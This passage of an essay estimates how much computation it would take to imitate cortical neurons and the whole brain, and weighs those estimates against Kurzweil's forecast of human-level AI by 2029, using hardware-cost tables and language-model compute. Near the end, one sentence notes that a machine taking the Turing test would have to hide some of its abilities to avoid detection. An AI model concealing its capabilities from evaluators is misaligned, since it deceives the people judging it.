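NMDA receptors are channels at excitatory synapses that open in response to the chemical messenger glutamate. At a neuron's resting voltage, magnesium ions block most of them, and a rise in the local voltage clears the block. In the standard formula, the unblocked fraction at V millivolts is 1 / (1 + 0.28e^(−0.08V)), or about 1 percent at −70 millivolts and 13 percent at −40. The effect of an incoming spike therefore depends on whether neighbouring synapses have been active. It also depends on timing, because the simulated NMDA current fades over about 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 for AMPA receptors, the other main kind of receptor at these synapses.

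To test how much the NMDA receptors matter, Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the model and raised the number of input spikes so that the cell still fired about once a second. A network with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) of 128 units then reached an AUC of 0.9913, compared with 0.9769 for a network of that size on the full cell. The dendrites had the same shape and ion channels in both versions, so most of the need for extra layers must come from the NMDA receptors. Even without them, the cell was more complex than an integrate-and-fire neuron, the textbook model that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. A single artificial unit can imitate that model, but it could not imitate this cell.

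A single branch is fairly simple. A network with four hidden units was enough to reproduce the effect of nine NMDA synapses on one branch of a simulated mouse neuron, including the branch's sensitivity to the order in which the synapses were active. Modeling a whole cell seems to require many layers because the cell combines dozens of such branches.

### From one cell to a whole brain

The network has about 10 million parameters, nearly all of them connection weights. If the program stores its intermediate results, each weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per millisecond. That gives 2 × 10^7 operations per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for the neuron. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 200 times Kurzweil's figure for copying a person and 200,000 times his figure for matching human abilities. It is also well above Carlsmith's range of 10^13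 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Five to eight layers of 128 units contain 640 to 1,024 artificial neurons, which is the source of the popular claim that one cortical neuron is equivalent to about a thousand artificial ones. London warned Quanta Magazine's readers against concluding that a real neuron is a thousand times as complex. The count is also a poor guide to the amount of computation required, because each of these units has on average more than 10,000 weights.

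The number of layers is also a poor measure of how much computation a network does. The first layer needs 1,278 × 128 weights, or about 164,000, for each millisecond of history it covers. A later layer needs only 128 × 128, or about 16,000. If the first layer covered 50 milliseconds, it would contain about 8 million of the seven-layer network's 10 million weights. The single-layer network that failed on the full cell covered 43 milliseconds. If the one that succeeded on the cell without NMDA receptors covered the same span, it had about 7 million weights. Removing the receptors would then have cut the layers needed from seven to one, but the arithmetic by only about 30 percent.

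Much of that arithmetic is unnecessary. Even when the inputs are very active, only about one in 80 carries a spike in a given millisecond, so most of the first layer's multiplications are by zero. With a 50-millisecond first layer, skipping them would cut the total to about a fifth.

Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, although most are the cerebellum's tiny granule cells. Counting only the fifth of neurons outside the cerebellum lowers the total to 4 × 10^20. We can instead scale by synapses. The simulated traffic corresponds to a cell with 10,000 synapses, so a brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses is equivalent to 10^10 to 10^11 such cells, which gives a total of 2 × 10^20 to 2 × 10^21. Correcting for cell size therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of ten at most.

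The assumption that this network imitates the neuron with the least possible computation matters far more. Beniaguev and colleagues called the network's size an upper bound, because their training might have missed a much smaller network that works as well. They released their data so that others could look for one.

### The same cell with 5,329 parameters

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found models of a neuron that are much smaller than convolutional networks. A convolutional network has no running memory, so it needs separate weights for each moment of the past it covers. Their model, the ELM neuron, instead keeps a small set of memory values that decay at different speeds. A small network updates these values every millisecond, using the new inputs and the current values. A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up neighbouring inputs along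 each dendritic branch.

The models in the table all fit the same simulated cell to an AUC of about 0.991. The FLOP/s figures assume two operations per parameter per millisecond. The ELM models also have to update a decaying current for each input, which could nearly double the figures for the smallest ones.

| Model | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
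| Convolutional network | about 10 million | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 10^8 | 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 10^7 | 10^18 |

The estimate fell by a factor of nearly 2,000 within about three years, although the simulated neuron hadn't changed. Most of the computing in the original estimate was due to an unsuitable type of network. The smallest model also weakens Bell's argument that software can't leave out ion channels. The model needs about as much computing per neuron as Sandberg and Bostrom allow for a spiking neural network, and a ten-thousandth of what they allow for simulating a neuron's electrophysiology.

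The critics are right that a neuron does more than add up its inputs. An integrate-and-fire model with 1,280 parameters reached an AUC of only 0.9117 on the same data. Fitting the data well required 10 to 20 memory values, far more than simple neuron models usually have, and a strongly nonlinear way of combining inputs. Branch-ELM also uses information about which synapses are neighbours, and its accuracy drops without it.

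How much more computation this extra complexity requires depends on the program. If both models update everything every millisecond, the smallest Branch-ELM needs only about four times as much computation as the integrate-and-fire model. The gap is wider if the program skips idle synapses, because Branch-ELM still has to recompute its memories at every step. The integrate-and-fire model then needs roughly 2 × 10^4 operations per second and Branch-ELM about 5 × 10^6, a difference of a little over two orders of magnitude, which is towards the lower end of Jonas's range. For 10^11 neurons, Branch-ELM would need 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, just above the top of Carlsmith's range, though an even smaller model may exist.

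### Real neurons and human neurons

All these figures are for imitating a simulated neuron. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, pointed this out to Quanta Magazine and added that real neurons might be more complex, since nobody can yet record a real neuron's full input and output. Imitating a living neuron could therefore require more than the 10 million parameters that were enough for the simulated one.

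The simulated cell also came from a rat. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues compared models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, three per species from each of four cortical layers. They trained a convolutional network of fixed size, with three layers of 128 units, to imitate each neuron. Neurons that the network imitated less accurately scored higher on an index that runs from 0 at an AUC of 0.999 to 1 at an AUC of 0.9. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22.

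The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Its press release, carried by AlphaGalileo, presents it as a challenge to the view that intelligence comes mainly from the number of neurons and their connections. But the index is logarithmic. The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network misranks about 0.6 percent of pairs of milliseconds for a typical human cell and 0.3 percent for a typical rat cell. This twofold difference in error can't be converted directly into FLOP/s, but it doesn't suggest a difference of several orders of magnitude.

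Size accounts for much of the difference. The total surface area of the dendrites explained 74 percent of the variation in the index. In layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, the dendrites of a human pyramidal cell average 11.6 millimetres in total length, compared with 5.5 in rodents, according to the review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. Synapses also matter. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but by less. Human synapses have stronger currents and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage, and adding either property alone raised the index only slightly.

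These models leave out voltage-dependent sodium and calcium channels in the dendrites, which behave unusually in human cells. Albert Gidon and colleagues reported in 2020 that some dendrites in human cortical tissue produce electrical spikes that are largest just above threshold and shrink as the input grows. A branch with this property can in principle compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both together, which an integrate-and-fire neuron can't do. This calculation is trivial for a computer, though, so the discovery is better evidence of what a neuron can do than of how much computation it would take to imitate one.

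Other recordings show that larger dendrites don't always have more influence on a cell's output. *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons* (2018) reports direct recordings from human layer 5 cells, whose dendrites are more electrically divided than a rat's. This division could allow more separate calculations, but the distant branches also excited the cell body less than in rats, even when they produced their own spikes. If a branch's activity rarely affects the cell's output, a model built only to reproduce that output can simulate the branch crudely.

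There is now evidence that dendrites act independently in living animals too. Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, reports on a study that imaged voltage in the dendrites of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. It found that dendrites can record past events and anticipate coming ones separately from the cell body. This makes it harder to dismiss dendritic computation as an artefact of simulations, but it doesn't give a figure for how much dendrites compute.

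### Does a circuit need such complex neurons?

Software can perform the same function as a neural circuit without reproducing every spike of every cell. Random input spikes, like those in the 2020 experiment, test a neuron's full range of responses, but the brain may use only part of that range.

The preprint *What can a neuron compute* (2026) describes a method for tuning the strengths and positions of the synapses on a simulated rat layer 5 cell. After tuning, the single cell classified images and sounds far better than an integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved 10-bit parity, which means determining whether the number of ones among ten binary digits is odd or even. The cell performed much worse when the dendrites' nonlinear mechanisms were removed. But a computer can solve 10-bit parity with nine exclusive-or operations, so a task can be impossible for a single simple unit and still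 need very little computation.

It is more useful to compare whole networks of simple neurons with whole networks of complex ones. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) trained networks of ELM neurons to add spoken digits and to predict text one character at a time. With the number of parameters fixed, neurons of intermediate complexity did best. On text, the best network had 512 neurons with 15 memory values each, or 1,024 neurons with 25 each when the number of parameters was four times as large. Intermediate complexity was also best when they fixed the number of FLOPs instead. These optimal neurons have about as many memory values as it took to imitate the rat cell, so the cortex's complicated neurons may be an efficient design. If so, their complexity would reduce the total computation needed, and software built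 from very simple units might need more computation than software built from moderately complex ones.

Better wiring can partly replace complex neurons. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, compared networks whose neurons received inputs from random sound frequencies with networks whose neurons each received a band of neighbouring frequencies. The orderly wiring improved the recognition of spoken digits, and it helped simple neurons most. With the most complex neurons they tried, the advantage disappeared. In a gesture-recognition task, where the orderly wiring followed the direction of motion, the advantage shrank but remained. An engineer may therefore be able to use simpler neurons than the brain does by choosing the wiring well, though nobody has measured how well this works in networks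 approaching the size of a brain.

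## What a larger estimate would do to the 2029 forecast

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 combines a schedule for hardware with a schedule for software. In the 2005 book it has four steps:

- A supercomputer reaches 10^16 cps early in the 2010s.
- $1,000 buys 10^16 cps by 2025, or by about 2020 with chips specialised for repetitive calculations and with idle computers borrowed over the internet.
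- Researchers reverse-engineer the brain and write software that does what its regions do, about a decade after the $1,000 hardware arrives.
- A machine with this hardware and software passes the Turing test by 2029.

His date for the Singularity, 2045, comes from a further calculation, in which $1,000 buys 10^26 cps by the mid-2040s.

The software step had the least support. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), Kurzweil expected effective models of most of the brain within two decades, mainly because the resolution of brain scans and the amount of data from them were doubling every year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he never converts this growth into a number of years, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. The neural-complexity objection threatens this step as well as the hardware steps, since a more complicated brain would presumably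 take longer to reverse-engineer. Kurzweil's reply about the size of errors addresses only the hardware.

### Ten doublings for a factor of a thousand

If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every T years and the estimate is too low by a factor of F, the hardware will arrive T × log2(F) years later than forecast. A thousandfold error requires about ten more doublings, a millionfold error about twenty, and a billionfold error about thirty.

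In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time at about a year and thought it was slowly shrinking. In chapter 3 he therefore calculates that the three errors would delay the Singularity by 8, 15 and 21 years. In chapter 9, where he answers the suggestion that protein filaments inside neurons perform quantum computation, he says the same errors would delay hardware that matches a brain by 9, 17 and 24 years. The Singularity delays may be shorter because he expects it to come later, when doublings would be faster.

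The form of the argument is sound, because exponential growth does turn a huge error in the estimate into a delay of a modest number of years. The length of that delay depends on the doubling time, T, which has turned out longer than Kurzweil expected. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, and that the doubling time is about sixteen months. Yearly doubling from 2005 to 2023 would have multiplied computing power per dollar by 2^18, or about 260,000.

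Other measurements show even slower improvement. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI. Their speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the GPUs used in machine learning. For the AI chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI finds a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3.

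### What $1,000 buys

A chip's speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Scientific simulations usually need 64 bits, but AI software can often use 16 or 8. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts 32-bit speeds and warns that they may therefore understate the speeds AI developers get.

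To compare chips fairly, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits of precision. By the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 of these "bit-operations" per second. At that rate, $1,000 bought roughly 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or twice as much at 8-bit. Another year of growth at the same pace would raise the 16-bit figure to about 1.3 × 10^14 by the end of 2026.

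Kurzweil's forecast of 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 by 2025 was therefore about a hundred times too high, or nearly sixty times at 8-bit precision. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would change these figures by less than a factor of two. AI chips are the kind of specialised hardware that he expected to bring the date forward to 2020, so he can't count that gain a second time.

The table extends each growth rate from the end of 2025 at 16-bit precision. It includes Kurzweil's figure for copying a person, 10^19, and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating ion currents throughout the brain, 10^22. The top row adds chapter 9's delays to Kurzweil's original date.

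| Doubling time | Delay for a thousandfold error | $1,000 buys 10^16 | $1,000 buys 10^19 | $1,000 buys 10^22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About a year and shrinking (Kurzweil, 2005) | 9 years | 2025 | 2034 | 2042 |
| 16 months (Kurzweil, 2024) | 13 years | 2035 | 2048 | 2061 |
| 1.7 years (AI chips bought 2023–2025) | 17 years | 2037 | 2054 | 2071 |
| 2.07 years (machine-learning GPUs) | 21 years | 2040 | 2060 | 2081 |
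| 2.46 years (all GPUs) | 25 years | 2042 | 2067 | 2091 |

The later dates assume decades of steady growth, so they are not predictions. But the delays show that Kurzweil's "only about eight years" was too short by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

### The lower figure of 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil lowers his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10^16 to 10^14 calculations per second, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of the book.

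This reduction is about as large as the shortfall in hardware. At 10^14, hardware that matches the brain costs $1,000 in about 2026, within a year or so of the original forecast. The new figure could still be right, since it is the low end of Kurzweil's regional estimates from 2005 and falls inside Carlsmith's range. But it is a tenth of what Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough, and it omits the safety margin Kurzweil added in 2005.

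According to the review, Kurzweil also argues that if 10^14 is too little, there will soon afterwards be enough computing power to simulate the protein activity in every neuron. "Soon" is hard to defend, because Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for tracking the states of protein complexes is 10^27 FLOP/s, 43 doublings above 10^14. At sixteen months per doubling, that would take 58 years.

Kurzweil leaves open how much detail copying a person would require. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* quotes him as saying that finding out "what level of brain emulation is sufficient" will be a major research project of the next two decades. He doubts that a copy would need every protein molecule.

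### Machines that cost more than $1,000

The $1,000 price matters for predicting when human-level AI will become cheap. The 2029 forecast requires only one machine that passes a test, and its owner could spend far more than $1,000.

Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was accurate. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 FLOP/s in 2011, and the American machine Titan reached 1.76 × 10^16 in 2012, both at 64-bit precision. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has since reached 1.2 × 10^18 at the same precision. It reached 9.95 × 10^18 in mixed precision, which uses shorter numbers where the calculation allows, according to Freethink's *Supercomputer uses machine learning to set new speed record*. That 2023 result is almost exactly the 10^19 Kurzweil estimated for copying a person. If he had underestimated the computing power needed to match human abilities by a factor of a thousand,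 a large enough supercomputer would still have existed six years before his 2029 deadline.

AI companies have built larger machines. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so a cluster of 100,000 has a peak speed of about 10^20 FLOP/s. At late-2025 prices, $10 billion buys chips with a combined speed of about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The next table applies those prices to the main estimates of the brain's computing power.

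| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil's 2024 figure | 10^14 | $1,100 |
| Kurzweil's 2005 figure for matching abilities | 10^16 | $110,000 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | $1.1 million |
| Smallest Branch-ELM model for every neuron | 10^18 | $11 million |
| Kurzweil's figure for copying a person | 10^19 | $110 million |
| Convolutional network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | $23 billion |
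| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | $110 billion |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | $110 trillion |

Measured by peak speed, existing clusters easily exceed every estimate up to 10^19 operations per second. A few of the richest companies could afford the chips for 2 × 10^21. Simulating ion currents for one brain would take well over half of the AI chips that Epoch AI tracked worldwide in 2025, and adding the cells' chemistry would cost about as much as the world economy produces in a year. These prices exclude servers, buildings and electricity.

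Kurzweil was largely right that a thousandfold error in his estimate would hardly affect the 2029 forecast, but his reason was wrong, because computing power per dollar has doubled more slowly than he expected. However, a buyer who pays a thousand times as much gets the equivalent of ten doublings at once, and governments and companies have been willing to pay.

### Memory and bandwidth

Peak speed overstates what these machines can do, because a chip can calculate only with numbers it has already fetched from memory. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* points out that ratings in FLOP/s mostly don't measure this movement of information, even though it takes time, space and wiring. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and can read about 3.35 terabytes from it per second. It can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

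Kurzweil estimated memory separately, putting a person's functional memory at 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes. Holding that much takes about 16 H100s, and supplying 10^16 FLOP/s takes 10, so the two requirements are similar. For a model that records every connection, he estimated 10^18 bits. Storing this in fast memory would take about 1.6 million H100s, while the 10^19 FLOP/s that he allowed for copying a person takes only 10,000. By his own figures, memory is therefore the larger obstacle to copying a brain, requiring more than a hundred times as many H100s as computation.

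Reading the memory can be just as demanding. Suppose a simulation stores one byte for each of 10^14 synapses and updates them all every millisecond. It has to read 10^17 bytes per second, which takes about 30,000 H100s, although 100 would be enough for the arithmetic at one operation per update. Software that skips idle synapses could reduce the reading by a factor of a thousand or more. In practice the saving would be smaller, because chips read memory in blocks and the synapses that each spike reaches are scattered across memory.

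The memory size and bandwidth of Nvidia's data-centre chips have also grown more slowly than their 16-bit speed, taking more than three years to double compared with about a year and a half. The dates in the first table are therefore probably too early for a detailed emulation.

### AI that nobody copied from the brain

The software step of the forecast did not happen as Kurzweil described it. Two decades after the Forbes article, neuroscientists had no effective models of most of the brain. AI developers made progress anyway, by training large neural networks on text, images and other data. They took the general idea of connected units from the brain but did not need to find out what each brain region does.

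This gives a more direct way to ask how much computing power intelligent behaviour takes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations for every active parameter, meaning every adjustable number that the model uses for that token. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. At 50 tokens per second, much faster than anyone talks, it needs:

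2 × 32 billion × 50 ≈ 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s

Handling long documents adds to this. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a higher estimate for leading models, 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token, or 5 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s at the same speed. Kurzweil's 10^16 would be enough to run at least 200 such models at once, or about 3,000 copies of Kimi K2. Even a model with a hundred times as many active parameters as Kimi K2 would need only 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The memory needed is closer to his estimate, since a trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 8 × 10^12 bits and he allowed 10^13.

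As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. This is strong evidence that reasoning and writing don't require a simulation of ion channels. However, the calculation above estimates only the computing power needed to run a language model. It doesn't include what a human brain needs to control a body and keep learning for a lifetime.

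It also leaves out training, which takes much more computation. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token of training data. Kimi K2's developers used 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. A machine running at 10^16 FLOP/s would need more than nine years to perform them.

The neural-complexity objection could still affect the forecast through the computation needed for training. Developers usually increase the training data roughly in proportion to the size of the model, so the computation for training grows with the square of the size. Suppose that matching the remaining human abilities took models that need a thousand times as much computation to run. Training them would take about a million times as much computation, which is twenty doublings instead of the ten in Kurzweil's calculation. At 1.7 years each, the delay would be 34 years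 unless developers spent more or found better methods. But this would happen only if those abilities were very different in kind from the ones models already have, and the complexity of dendrites is weak evidence that they are.

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. The test would follow rules he agreed for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which he considers much harder than the usual ones. He notes that the machine would have to hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to any mathematical problem would give it away. He also reports that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his date by May 2022 and later moved to as early as 2026.

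When Science Friday asked Kurzweil why he had been right when other experts expected human-level AI to take a century, he credited his graph of computing power per dollar. The graph explains part of his success, because neural networks with many layers were impractical until computing became cheap, and he had expected it to become cheap when many others gave the matter little thought. But computing power per dollar rose more slowly than he predicted, and he could not have learned from the graph that training on data would make most of the reverse engineering of the brain unnecessary.
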